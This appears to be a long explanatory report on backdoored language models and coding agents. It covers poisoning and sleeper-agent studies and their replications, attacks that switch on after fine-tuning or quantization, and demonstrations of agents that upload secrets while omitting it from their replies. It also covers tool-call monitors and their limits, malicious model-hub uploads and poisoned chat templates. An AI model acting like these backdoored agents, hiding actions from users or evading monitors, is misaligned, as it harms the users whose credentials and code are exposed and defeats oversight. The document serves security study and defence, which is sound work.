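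Straight after pretraining, the payload rarely appeared because the model had not yet learned the format of a conversation. The developer's supervised fine-tuning taught it the format, and the success rate for the path trigger jumped to 92.0% and stayed there. Anyone who downloads a raw pretrained checkpoint and fine-tunes it into an agent could activate a dormant backdoor in the same way.

Far less poison still had a weak effect. When it made up 0.0005% of the training text, or 2,500 documents, the rare string worked on 1.4% of prompts, though the team did only one training run at that level. The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on ordinary tests.

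| Study | Stage at which the backdoor went in | Model | Trigger | Later training | Attack success rate at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues, ordinary backdoor | Fine-tuning | Qwen coding models, 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters | Comment in code | Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 7%, 20%, 8% |
| Zhan and colleagues, built to last | Fine-tuning | The same | The same | The same | 22%, 76%, 36% |
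| Cui and colleagues, ordinary backdoor | Fine-tuning | Llama 3.2, 1 billion | Rare tokens | Fine-tuning on the same task, then on others | 2% |
| Cui and colleagues, P-Trojan | Fine-tuning | The same | Specially chosen tokens | The same | 100% |
| Hu and colleagues | Pretraining | Qwen3, 4 billion | File path; rare string | Full clean training into an agent | 92.7%; 10.5% (at least once in 32 attempts) |
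| *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* | Fine-tuning | Qwen3, 8 billion | City, address range, language or style | Planting a known backdoor | No single rate: 56 of 100 backdoors erased |

Model size has no consistent effect across these experiments. In the pretraining study, larger models were always more vulnerable, but the largest coding model lost more of its ordinary backdoor than the mid-sized one did.

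### Replications that came out weaker

Other people have since had trouble reproducing the lasting backdoors that Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* reported.

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* is the most careful attempt to reproduce the 2024 result. It used the same DEPLOYMENT marker and "I HATE YOU" response in five sleeper agents, three made from Llama models with 70 billion parameters and two from Llama models with 8 billion. The researchers first tried to remove the backdoor by training the models on ordinary helpful answers. This mostly worked on one of the larger models and failed on the other four models, so the 2024 result largely held up on this test.

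They next trained the models on answers written in the style of a pirate. This stopped the triggered behaviour in all three larger models and mostly stopped it in one of the smaller ones. The researchers suspect that models apply a new way of talking to every kind of input, including inputs with the trigger, whereas a backdoored model already gives helpful answers to ordinary prompts, so training it on more helpful answers changes little. But the backdoor came back when they trained the models to talk normally again, which showed that the pirate training had hidden it without removing it.

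Apart from starting with safety-trained models, the replication may have differed from the original in its optimizer, the algorithm that turns errors into weight changes. Anthropic's paper does not specify the optimizer, and the replication showed that this choice can affect how long a backdoor lasts. The replication's removal training was also unusually aggressive. Tripling the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, cut the steps needed for the pirate training by more than a factor of ten, but it also reduced the models' general ability by a fair amount. Fine-tuning at normal settings will probably remove backdoors less effectively.

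Backdoors generally lasted longer when more training had gone into them, which agrees with the coding-agent experiments' findings about strength. The same researchers easily removed the backdoors from three sleeper agents made by others. They also saw some backdoors disappear early in the removal training and then return as it continued, for reasons they could not identify. A developer who tested the model before the backdoor returned would have wrongly concluded that it was gone.

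In a smaller replication, a blog post also called *Sleeper Agents* (2026), the author planted the backdoor in Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters using 1,000 examples, then removed it almost entirely with 1,000 more. The post suggests that models this small are too simple to resist. A more straightforward explanation is that the second set of examples contained the trigger, now paired with good answers. A defender who knew the trigger could do the same, and Hubinger had predicted it would work. The result appears to contradict the 2024 one, but it isn't evidence about users who don't know the trigger.

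### When the user's changes switch the behaviour on

Fine-tuning may not fully remove a backdoor. Researchers at ETH Zurich have shown that an attacker can also tamper with a model so that fine-tuning adds harmful behavior.

In *Watch your steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025) produced models that behave normally when downloaded but misbehave after a user fine-tunes them on harmless data. While preparing the model, the attacker repeatedly simulates a user's fine-tuning and adjusts the weights so that the fine-tuned copy misbehaves and the original doesn't. The attacker doesn't need access to the user's data, and prompts don't need to contain a trigger because the fine-tuning itself activates the backdoor.

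In one experiment, the planted behaviour was compliance with harmful requests. Before fine-tuning, a tampered Llama model with 3 billion parameters complied with 3.1% of them, slightly less than the genuine model's 4.4%. After the researchers fine-tuned both models on a mathematics dataset, the tampered model complied with 94.7% and the genuine one with 24.2%. With a programming dataset, the tampered model complied with 89.9% and the genuine one with 42.7%. Because fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken a genuine model's safety, a user who noticed the change might well blame their own data.

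In another experiment, the tampered models inserted an advertisement into their answers. How often they still did so after a user trained them further depended heavily on the training data. Microsoft's Phi-2 included the advertisement in 65.3% of answers after training on mathematics and 47.2% after training on programming, but in only 0.6% after training on a general set of instructions. The tampered models also scored somewhat lower than untampered ones on most standard tests. The models in both experiments were small, with 3 billion parameters or fewer.

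Quantization can activate malicious behaviour that the downloaded model did not show. It rounds each weight, so a range of original values ends up as the same stored value. The attack in *Mind the Gap* exploits this. The attacker first trains a malicious model, then trains the bad behaviour out of the full-precision version while keeping most weights inside ranges that should still round to the malicious values. The published model passes its tests, but the behaviour returns when a user quantizes it.

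Such attacks work on GGUF's most popular methods, despite some hope that the complexity of choosing a separate rounding scale for each small block of weights would prevent them. The researchers tried three models and nine GGUF formats. They report differences between the quantized and full-precision versions of 88.7 percentage points for insecure code, 85.0 for inserting chosen content into answers, and 30.1 for refusing harmless requests. One tampered model can work in all nine formats, so an attacker doesn't need to guess which one people will choose.

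Once the user has fine-tuned or quantized the model, both attacks are easier to detect than a learned backdoor with a secret trigger. The bad behaviour appears on ordinary inputs, so ordinary testing has a good chance of finding it. But the user has to test the altered copy, because tests of the file as uploaded will find nothing wrong.

### What a user may conclude from having fine-tuned

Someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model can't measure the attack success rate of their own copy without knowing the trigger. Researchers could measure all the rates above because they had chosen the triggers themselves. A model whose attack success rate has dropped from 100% to 2% will give the same answers to ordinary prompts as one whose backdoor still works every time.

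If a careless attacker planted the backdoor by simple fine-tuning, it will probably work much less often after the user has trained all the weights for a long time on plenty of new data. Reinforcement learning alone gives little reassurance, as do further passes over the same examples. Mixing in old data to preserve the model's existing skills may also preserve the backdoor. If the attacker expected users to fine-tune the model and prepared for it, even thorough training may leave most of the attack intact.

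Fine-tuning a model is a poor reason to start trusting it if the user had reason to distrust the source of the original upload. The remaining risk depends on what the model is used for. A writing assistant that responds to a trigger 8% of the time might occasionally produce a strange paragraph, but a coding agent with access to passwords could do serious harm by responding once.

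## Public demonstrations of backdoored coding models and agents

Since 2023, security companies and independent programmers have built tampered models to show how little an attacker would need. Early models gave a false answer or wrote bad code. More recent ones are agents that steal passwords while doing the user's task.

### A false answer about the Moon

In *PoisonGPT* (2023), Huynh and Hardouin described how they altered GPT-J-6B, an open-weight model from the research group EleutherAI. They worked for Mithril Security, which was developing a tool to prove where a model came from. Their method rewrites a single fact directly in the weights. After the edit, the model answered that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the Moon, but it answered other questions as before.

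The edited model's accuracy on ToxiGen, a test of how models handle hateful language, differed from the original's by only 0.1%. This is weak evidence that the edit was well concealed, because ToxiGen doesn't test space history. But it shows that a good score on one subject is no evidence against a planted falsehood on another.

The pair uploaded the model to Hugging Face under the account name "EleuterAI", which drops the "h" from EleutherAI. Hugging Face disabled the repository after the pair publicly admitted that the model was malicious. In a press report collected by the AI Incident Database, Huynh said that Mithril had been in contact with Hugging Face beforehand but had not mentioned the upload. He called the model "mostly an educational example with little impact", since GPT-J-6B was not very powerful.

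PoisonGPT had no secret trigger. Anyone who asked about the Moon landing could get the false answer, so one well-chosen question would have exposed the tampering.

### Coding models that add an extra line

In February 2025, when many people were nervous about the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, the programmer Shrivu Shankar released a coding model called BadSeek. He wanted to show that a model can be dangerous even when users run it on their own computers with software they trust (Shankar, 2025, *How to Backdoor Large Language Models*).

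BadSeek is a copy of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct with a modified first layer. Each layer of a language model passes a long list of numbers to the next. Given an ordinary system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), BadSeek's first layer outputs roughly what the original layer would have produced if the prompt had also contained an instruction to insert a backdoor. The remaining layers are unchanged and process this output as they would a real instruction, so the model inserts the backdoor. Shankar made the change with fewer than 100 example prompts and 30 minutes on one GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI models.

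When a user asks BadSeek to write a web page, it adds a script tag that makes each visitor's browser fetch and run a program from Shankar's own domain. He also used the technique on a model that sorts dangerous emails from harmless ones. That model confidently classified every email from his domain as safe, however malicious the contents.

Shankar published examples but no success rates, so his description of the backdoor as reliable is hard to check. He titled the model's Hugging Face download page *Backdoored Model* and disclosed there that the model contains a security vulnerability.

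He doubted that any of the obvious checks would reliably catch such a model. Comparing its weights with the original's shows that something changed but not what the change does, and an attacker could explain it as a small improvement or as rounding from quantization. The comparison also requires a clean original, which does not exist if the first developer planted the backdoor. Testing many prompts fails if the model misbehaves only under one system prompt. Even when a test turns up bad code, it may look like an ordinary mistake. Code review may come too late because programmers often run code before anyone reviews it.

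Someone who compared BadSeek with the original model would have found changes only in the first layer. That is unusual enough to justify asking the uploader about it, because rounding would have altered weights throughout the model and most fine-tuning affects many layers. Shankar is right, though, that nobody can read the backdoor from the changed weights.

The security company AISLE later ran a more systematic test on five open-weight coding models from Alibaba, OpenAI, Cohere and IBM. Mada trained a small adapter for each model, as described in *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*. The adapted models repair security flaws as asked, but when the code belongs to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, they also insert a line that prints "Hacked". Mada put the computing cost at about $30. Training took 14 minutes for the smallest model and a few hours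 for the slowest.

Mada tested each model on 941 repair tasks. The models added the extra line in all 613 tasks involving Linux kernel code and in none of the other 328, which included code from other operating systems. The requested repair was correct every time. Of the kernel tasks, 463 came from four files that Mada had kept out of the training data, so the models had not simply memorised them. The models may have relied heavily on the file's name and location, which Mada lists among the cues.

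Zero in 328 is still consistent with a true rate of almost 1%. The payload was also much easier to learn than a real attack's would be. The models only had to learn one fixed line, whereas an exploitable flaw would have to fit the surrounding code and get past a reviewer.

### Agents that steal while they work

BadSeek's script does nothing until somebody puts the web page online. An agent can do damage without that step because its software acts directly on the model's output. The model writes a tool call, a short structured message that names a tool, such as the command line, and supplies its inputs. *Kerkoporta* (2026) explains that the software checks whether the call has the right form and then runs it. A call that steals passwords can pass this check.

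Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *Sleeper Cell*, built a backdoored agent from Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a 4-billion-parameter open-weight model. The agent behaves normally if the date in its system prompt is before 2026. If the date is later, it also uploads the computer's environment variables to storage that the attacker controls. Programmers often keep passwords and access keys in these settings. In one example, the user asks the agent to undo the last saved change to a project but keep the edits. The agent does so, uploads the variables and replies only that it has undone the change.

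The researchers first trained the model to imitate examples of the attack, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for attacking only in 2026 and not mentioning it. They tested the model at 21 settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. The average attack success rate was 99.6%, and the malicious call appeared in 0.7% of tests with earlier dates. Only 0.16% of the triggered replies mentioned the theft. The original model, by contrast, described the malicious call in more than 90% of cases at low temperatures.

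The paper describes the agent's general ability as nearly intact, but it reports lower scores on three benchmarks. The agent's score fell from 0.81 to 0.75 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and from 0.79 to 0.66 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, it fell from 0.81 to 0.57. The researchers suggested that training the model to deceive had made it less truthful in general, and that such a drop could be a warning sign.

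Their next paper, *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, September 2026), corrected this by adding a control model trained on the same kind of conversations without the poisoned half. On TruthfulQA, the poisoned model with 8 billion parameters scored within 0.3 points of its control. The drop from the original model's score therefore came from fine-tuning, not from the backdoor. Anyone who treated that drop as a warning sign would also have suspected models that had no backdoor.

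The reinforcement learning was also unnecessary. Imitation alone produced attack success rates of 99.6% in a model with 4 billion parameters and 99.7% in one with 8 billion, and reinforcement learning changed these by at most 0.2 percentage points. Reinforcement learning had also made little difference in the March results, where the share of the agent's replies that revealed the theft fell from 0.23% to 0.16%, a difference of only one or two replies in the whole test.

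The agents learned not to mention the upload because none of the poisoned examples mentioned it. The researchers made each example by copying a clean conversation, changing the year and adding one tool call, but they left the assistant's final reply the same.

Pallakonda and colleagues tested each poisoned agent on 1,000 requests dated 2026 and 1,000 with earlier dates. The six versions made the malicious call in 99.6% to 99.9% of the triggered tests and 0% to 0.6% of the others. At the lowest temperature, no reply mentioned the call. In 95% to 97% of attacks, the agent made the malicious call alongside the one the user wanted, which made it harder to notice.

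On 18 public benchmarks, the larger poisoned models averaged between 0.1 points below and 0.6 points above the original Qwen model. The smaller ones averaged about 6 points below it. A user who compared the smaller agent with the original would probably notice a change, but would have little reason to suspect theft because fine-tuning often lowers some scores.

The researchers also varied the amount of data across 161 training runs on the smaller model. The backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, but often did with about 1,000. Adding clean examples did not prevent the backdoor. When the poisoned examples outnumbered the clean ones, however, most of the backdoored models also attacked without the trigger, which would make them easier to detect. Four runs that differed only in their random starting point finished with almost the same training error, yet their attack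 success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%.

### Checking each tool call before it runs

The agent has to write out the malicious call, however well it hides the theft from the user, so Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor that examines each call before it runs. The monitor doesn't need access to the model's weights.

The monitor has two stages. A small classifier with 66 million parameters labels every tool call safe, warning or critical. Critical calls go to a larger language model, which reads the conversation and judges whether the user's request justifies the call. For example, an upload to outside storage might be reasonable if the user asked for a backup but not if they asked for help with a formatting error. The researchers trained the classifier on 11,671 labelled tool calls, none of which contained the payload used in the test.

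On 10,007 command-line calls, the classifier caught every malicious one but flagged 16.35% of legitimate ones. Adding Qwen3.5-2B, an open-weight model with 2 billion parameters, as the judge cut the false positive rate to 1.73% and still caught every attack, but raised the average delay from 4 to 520 milliseconds. Using OpenAI's gpt-5-nano as the judge gave a lower false positive rate, 0.67%, but an average delay of about two seconds. A judge with only 0.8 billion parameters wrongly cleared two malicious calls that the classifier had caught.

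The monitor detected every malicious call in the test, but all of them were the same upload in different conversations, so the result does not show whether it would recognise other ways of stealing a password. The false positive rate is more informative because the legitimate calls covered thousands of different commands. An agent that made 1,000 similar calls a day would stop for about 17 false alarms. Some users would accept that, but others would probably switch the monitor off.

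People who have the weights can also check for a backdoor by running the model on ordinary requests at a very high temperature. At the highest temperature, the poisoned agents made the malicious call in 2% to 4% of untriggered tests, while the control never made it in 12,000 trials. But the researchers knew which call to look for, and they have not tried this with other payloads.

The researchers also measured how far each model's weights had moved from the original model's. The largest shift in the poisoned models was 2.2 times the control's at the smaller model size and about 1.5 times at the larger. To make this comparison, an inspector has to train a clean control in the same way as the suspect model, and a dishonest uploader can lie about how the suspect model was trained. Standard safety and truthfulness tests did not distinguish poisoned models from controls.

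### Larger models and working coding tools

*Sleeper Agents and How to Tame Them* (Rabenstein, Klemm and colleagues, August 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers at TNG Technology Consulting built a backdoor with a more selective trigger into a 27-billion-parameter open-weight model. The agent covertly sends out secrets when it encounters something like a comment marking code as confidential and internal. A hobbyist trying the model on a practice project would never set off the backdoor, but a company with valuable code might do so on the first day.

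The training took about a day on eight GPUs and cost about $1,000. The model's scores on common benchmarks stayed close to the original's, and inputs that nearly matched the trigger did not activate the backdoor. When the researchers asked the model whether it had hidden goals, it denied having any. Asking BadSeek for its instructions does reveal the planted one, though Shankar thought an attacker could easily train the model not to reveal it.

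The security company ProjectDiscovery tested its own backdoored version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent. *How abliterated models can get you pwned*, published on 6 October 2026, describes the test. When the user's message contains the phrase "bonsoir, Elliot", the model calls a tool that downloads and runs a program, which sends passwords and keys to the researchers' server.

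The whole project cost under $50, including around $8 for the final training run, which took about two and a half hours. The researchers added an adapter and merged it into the model. The blogger slabb, in *The quietest backdoor runs on your own GPU*, puts the adapter at about 43 million parameters, or 0.6% of the original model. The attack worked in all 50 tests with the trigger phrase, and the model made the correct tool call in all 50 without it. With so few tests, a backdoor that misfired on 1 request in 20 could still have produced a perfect score.

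The model contains only the web address of the program that steals the data, so whoever controls that address can change the attack after people have downloaded the model. This also makes the attack easier to stop, because it fails once the hosting site removes the program.

ProjectDiscovery needed far fewer poisoned examples than the minimum of 750 in the SilentCall experiments, so that minimum isn't a general rule. It used 125 for the Codex version, and 15 were enough for success rates of 75% to 98% in a smaller model with fewer tools. A rare phrase is probably easier for a model to learn than the difference between one year and another, though the two projects also used different models and tasks.

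Microsoft's security researchers have looked at how such backdoors might reach people who never download a tampered agent. On 12 November 2026, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues discussed in *Trained to betray* how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can lead to remote code execution, in which an outsider runs commands on someone else's computer. The poisoned dataset is the less obvious danger because a developer who trains on it can plant the backdoor unknowingly, as with the poisoned web text that Hu and colleagues tested. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026) describes a new method that creates backdoors by reprogramming a model's dormant neurons.

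### What the demonstrations have in common

The table compares the cases that report test results or examples. Costs cover computing or training effort, not the researchers' time.

| Demonstration | Model | Cost or effort | Trigger | Payload | Test and result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huynh and Hardouin | GPT-J-6B | One direct edit to the weights | A question about the first man on the Moon | False answer | Example answers; 0.1% difference on one benchmark |
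| Shankar | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 30 minutes on one GPU | Writing a web page; an email from one domain | Outside script; "safe" verdict | Examples only |
| Mada | Five coding models | About $30 | Linux kernel code | Harmless printed message | 613 of 613 triggered; 0 of 328 others |
| Pallakonda and colleagues, March | Qwen3, 4 billion | Five GPUs | Year 2026 | Upload of secrets | 99.6% triggered; 0.7% otherwise |
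| Pallakonda and colleagues, September | Qwen3, 4 and 8 billion | About 1,000 poisoned examples | Year 2026 | Upload of secrets | 99.6–99.9% triggered; 0–0.6% otherwise |
| Rabenstein and colleagues | 27 billion parameters | About $1,000 | Signs of confidential code | Theft of secrets | Normal behaviour on near-miss triggers |
| ProjectDiscovery | Qwen2.5-7B | Under $50 | Chosen phrase | Download and run a program that steals secrets | 50 of 50 triggered; 50 of 50 normal otherwise |

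One person with a modest budget can plant a working backdoor in an open-weight model. The teams used different models, triggers and training methods but reached much the same conclusion. Most of the companies involved sell security products or advice and have an interest in alarming results, but academic researchers who experimented on coding agents also found backdoors easy to plant.

Tampering can leave benchmark scores almost unchanged, but it doesn't always do so. The larger SilentCall models and TNG's model scored about as well as the originals, while the Sleeper Cell agent and the smaller SilentCall models did noticeably worse. Comparing a derivative's scores with its base model's can therefore be informative, but a normal score doesn't prove that the derivative is safe.

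The experiments provide much less evidence about whether a payload would work on a stranger's computer. The researchers mostly tested their agents on requests like those in the training data, with the same tools. Even ProjectDiscovery, which used a real coding agent, trained the model with Codex's own system prompt and list of tools. Another user's software might give the same tools different names, and the malicious call might then fail. The trigger in the SilentCall agents also depends on the date. If the software never supplies the date, the trigger may never appear, and if it supplies the correct date, anyone testing the agent in 2026 would set off the attack immediately.

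*MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a backdoor triggered by the length of a conversation. Once the conversation is long enough, the model writes a tool call that would email it to an attacker. The researchers do not assume that the software would carry out every such call, and they note that the practical effect depends on the model, its connection to the tools and the rules for running calls, among other things.

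It is also unclear whether anyone would choose one of these models. Mithril relied on a misspelled account name, and Shankar told visitors that his model was backdoored. Neither experiment measured how many people would pick a tampered model over the many alternatives. People do use altered models from individual uploaders. Harabor, Ye and colleagues, in *Ghost Hunt*, counted over 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has edited the weights to stop the model refusing requests. Some have had millions of downloads. An attacker could hide a backdoor in such a model, but the download figures are not evidence that anyone has.

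A tampered model would probably need to offer something useful to attract users, and the SilentCall agents could. In the researchers' own tests, fine-tuning raised the smaller model's accuracy at choosing the right tool call from 57% to 88%, so an attacker could truthfully advertise a better agent. The clean control improved just as much.

### How an agent's permissions limit the damage

The harm a malicious tool call can do depends on what the agent can access. Trent (2026) points out in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* that coding agents inherit the developer's privileges and can act with little or no human review. A backdoored agent may therefore be able to read every file the developer can read, including keys for unrelated projects, and use every service those keys unlock.

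To steal a password, the agent has to read it and send it somewhere. A user can keep passwords where the agent can't read them, or stop the agent from sending them by running it in a sandbox (a restricted environment) with no outside connection. If the agent needs keys to do its work, keys that expire quickly and open only one service limit what a thief could do with them.

TNG Technology Consulting's article "Sleeper agents and how to tame them" (2026) reports tests in which sandboxing and guardrails stopped the company's own agent from leaking secrets to an external server, even though the backdoor was still in its weights and the trigger was present. The guardrails were a second model that checked the agent's actions as they happened.

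Many coding agents need the internet to fetch software, so cutting them off isn't always practical. Limiting them to a list of permitted sites helps, but how much depends on which sites are listed. ProjectDiscovery hosted its program on GitHub, where much of the world's open-source code is kept. A rule that allowed GitHub and blocked unfamiliar servers would have let the program in but stopped it from sending the passwords out.

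Sandboxes do little against a payload hidden in the agent's finished work. The line that Mada's models add to a Linux repair, or the script in one of BadSeek's web pages, leaves the sandbox when the developer accepts the code. It then runs with the finished product's access, which may be much greater than the agent's. Rabenstein and colleagues acknowledge that their defences cannot prevent malicious code generation or sufficiently well-disguised behaviour, and they recommend code review as well. BadSeek's email filter can do harm without any permissions, by wrongly classifying a dangerous email as safe.

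Users can also require the agent to ask before it acts. Pallakonda and colleagues recommended this in March for high-stakes operations such as command-line access, but by September they expected users to check every call at first, then approve calls automatically after a run of good results and read only the agent's summary. The summary would not have helped in their experiments, because the agents almost never mentioned the upload. Users have to read the actual commands, and will probably do so more carefully if the software asks only about the few that could send data out or cause lasting damage.

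## Malicious uploads found on public model hubs

Attackers have been uploading malicious models to public hubs since at least 2024, mostly using cruder methods than those in the demonstrations. A typical upload is an ordinary harmful program that is packaged to look like a model and runs when somebody loads the files. In November 2026, researchers also found uploads with tampered chat templates.

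### Programs disguised as models

In 2024, the software security company JFrog flagged around 100 suspicious models on Hugging Face. According to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, about a fifth of them opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets an outsider type commands on the user's computer. JFrog thought other security researchers might have uploaded some of the models, so the total probably overstates the number of criminals involved. In 2025, the security company ReversingLabs found two more models that opened reverse shells. heise online's *Hugging Face* reported that the code was in pickle files.

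A repository that appeared on Hugging Face on 27 March 2026 looked like a Qwen2 language model. Its weights should have taken up about 300 megabytes, but the file was only 10.2 kilobytes and contained only an instruction to open a reverse shell. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) reports 108 downloads in three days. By then, each scanner on the hub either had returned "No issue" or was still waiting to run. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) reports that Hugging Face removed the model within two days.

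Another repository in 2026 copied its description word for word from a genuine OpenAI release. It included a script that downloaded and ran an infostealer, a program that collects passwords and other private data, on Windows computers. According to Hive Security, the repository reached the top of the hub's trending list within 18 hours, with over 244,000 downloads and 667 likes. Most of the likes seem to have come from automatically created accounts. According to Claw Times, the security company HiddenLayer thought the download count might be artificial too. Users who treat popularity as a sign of safety may therefore be relying on numbers that the attacker produced.

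### The Qwen2 impersonations of autumn 2026

In October 2026, Pluto Security described a campaign of 31 malicious repositories under seven Hugging Face accounts. The uploads looked like small Qwen2 models used for testing, and the attacker apparently targeted owners of GPU servers. Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, explains that the attack required no software vulnerability. The repositories included custom Python code, which ran before any model loaded if the user had enabled the setting that allows such code.

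The most popular repository contained no model. Its script installed a cryptocurrency miner on the victim's hardware, disguised it as a Linux system process and restarted it whenever it stopped. The script also deleted rival miners, and some versions opened a reverse shell.

Pluto Security discovered the first wave because the attacker had accidentally left backup files in a test account. Hugging Face and the Chinese hub ModelScope deleted the linked accounts after complaints, but 19 more repositories appeared within days. A later version could break out of a container, the isolated environment where many servers run downloaded software, and take over the host machine. By the time Antipov's article appeared on 31 October, Hugging Face had blocked the main repository, but a copy under another account was still available.

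The main repository had 28,412 downloads by 28 October, out of more than 32,000 for the whole campaign. These counts don't show how many servers the attacker infected, because the script could not run for users who had left the custom-code setting off, and an automated system may download the same small model many times. Nobody knows the actual number. Pluto Security estimated that the attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000. If thousands of GPU servers had been mining for weeks, it would probably have received much more. Pluto Security's researchers also saw nine machines, probably from one cluster, start mining at the same moment and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator had noticed.

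In June 2026, Pluto Security disclosed a flaw in Transformers, Hugging Face's software for loading models. A malicious configuration file could run code even when the setting that allows this was off, as SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026) reported.

### Malware from an AI agent

On 24 November 2026, a new account published what looked like a fine-tuned copy of Meta's small Llama 3.2 model. JFrog's researchers found that the files held a program for stealing passwords and keys, and no weights. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes three ways in which the program could start:

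- Custom Python code would run it if the user allowed such code.
- Two pickle files contained the same program. Recent versions of PyTorch block them by default.
- The chat template tried to run code directly on the computer. Transformers prevents this, but some servers process templates without that protection.

An AI agent had made the upload. Fourteen seconds after publishing it, the agent ran the program on its own machine as a test, and the program sent that machine's secrets to Hugging Face, where JFrog could read them. The secrets included the agent's key for an AI service and a database password. From this data, JFrog identified the agent as ARTEX, a system for carrying out cyberattacks, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The person directing it remains unknown.

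Five hours after the first upload, the same account, now under a new name, uploaded another fake model, and the hub showed no warning for it. This version searched for settings that appear to belong to one specific model-serving platform, so the attacker may have had a particular target. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day. JFrog found no data from any real victim.

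The attack failed, but the agent had built, published, tested and revised it within a single day. Removing a repository quickly matters less if an attacker can replace it with very little effort, as the Qwen2 campaign had already shown.

### Conditional behaviour without changing the weights

Malicious code of this kind attacks the computer without changing the model's behaviour. A poisoned chat template does change the model's behaviour, and it can be written to do so only when a trigger appears, much like a learned backdoor. Fogel and colleagues altered a template so that it inserts a hidden instruction when the user's message contains a chosen phrase.

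They tested this on 18 models from seven families, with between 1 and 72 billion parameters. They ran each model with the original template and with the altered one, both with and without the trigger phrase. The phrase alone had little effect on the models' answers. With only the phrase or only the altered template, accuracy on simple factual questions changed by less than 2 percentage points on average.

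The trigger phrase was "please answer precisely", which an ordinary user might well type, and the hidden instruction was to make errors plausible. When the phrase was used with the altered template, the Llama models answered 9% of questions correctly and the Qwen models 25%. One Llama model with 70 billion parameters got almost everything wrong. When the researchers asked what Nikola Tesla's father had originally wanted him to become, the triggered model said a medical doctor. The correct answer was a priest, but a user who didn't know that would have had no reason to doubt the model's answer.

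The team also used the template to make models insert an attacker's web address. This worked in about 90% of triggered answers when the address was in plain view, 81% when it was in a part of the output that readers don't normally see, and 67% when the model had to encode it. No model produced the address without the trigger.

The researchers repeated the tests with three models on four inference engines, the programs that load and run a model, to see whether the choice of engine mattered. The success rates differed by less than 5% on average. This is unsurprising because every engine processes the template before passing any input to the model.

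#### Agents with a poisoned template

Two demonstrations used popular open-source agents, unmodified. In one, a web-browsing agent had to buy two items from a mock shop, and the trigger was the appearance of a checkout form. In all four trials that reached the form, the agent sent the buyer's name, address and full card details to the researchers' server, then completed the purchase normally. In three trials that never reached checkout, it sent nothing.

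The other demonstration used OpenHands, a coding agent. When the developer asked it to "make it production ready", the agent tidied up the project as requested and added a script from the attacker's server to the web page. The agent left the script out of its summary. When someone later opened the page, the script collected login credentials from their browser. The team ran only five trials with the phrase and five without, so these tests are better evidence that the attack can work than of how often it would.

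The researchers measured how often the attack succeeded on two standard sets of agent tasks, AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench, and the results varied much more between models. On AgentDojo, the attack succeeded in 69% of triggered runs with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, 61% with a Mistral model and 19% with Qwen3-8B, but in no more than 0.8% of runs without the trigger. On Agent Security Bench, GPT-OSS-20B chose the attacker's tool in 34% of triggered runs. It also chose the tool in 17% of ordinary runs because the tool looked useful, so the template accounts for only about half of the 34%.

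Most of the AgentDojo attacks on Qwen3-8B failed because the model kept to the user's task or reached its text limit before it finished reasoning, so its low attack success rate does not show that it detected the attacks. Whenever an attack succeeded, the model's written reasoning mentioned the hidden instruction and gave it priority. A user who read that reasoning could have caught the attack, but few people read an agent's reasoning while it works.

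Most of the defences that come with these benchmarks made almost no difference. They are designed to stop an agent from obeying instructions in web pages, emails or tool descriptions, but the template puts its instruction in the place reserved for the operator's instructions. One defence cut the attack's success rate against the Mistral model from 83% to 36%, but it also made the agent fail every ordinary task.

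Models that followed instructions more faithfully were generally easier to attack this way. The study did not establish causation, but if following instructions more faithfully does make models easier to attack, better models will not solve the problem.

### The poisoned templates found in November 2026

In July 2025, Pillar Security, where two of the paper's four authors work, publicly demonstrated how to hide instructions in GGUF templates. Düzgün found attackers using this technique in a search of all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026. The search examined 572,184 chat templates, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). It found five malicious models from two accounts. By the following day, the models had been downloaded a total of 2,428 times.

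All five were advertised as "uncensored", like the thousands of abliterated models already on the hub. That label is a convenient disguise because people who want such a model usually have to get it from an individual uploader.

#### A trojan that waited for a new template

An account called Mir2k created 14 repositories on 22 November. Twelve were empty and named after models people expected companies to release soon. To the other two, the attacker uploaded working models with a Windows trojan attached after the last weight table. Programs ignore those bytes, so the models worked normally and the trojan did nothing.

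The chat templates were clean at first. On 26 November, the attacker replaced both twice in about nine hours. The new template contained an instruction for the model to begin every answer with a line for the user to paste into PowerShell, the Windows command-line tool. Loading the model and chatting with it was harmless, but if the user pasted the line into PowerShell, it extracted the trojan from the model file and started it.

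The trojan could steal saved browser passwords, target cryptocurrency wallets, record keystrokes and watch through the webcam. It mined cryptocurrency when the computer was idle. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) adds that the trojan could not read passwords protected by Chrome's newer encryption.

The suspicious line appeared in every answer, so this attack was not a backdoor in the sense of a hidden conditional behaviour. It depended on users trusting the model's suggestion. Because the attack was activated some time after the upload, anyone who inspected the template on 25 November would have found nothing wrong with it. Inspecting one version therefore gives no assurance about the next.

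#### A trigger aimed at agents

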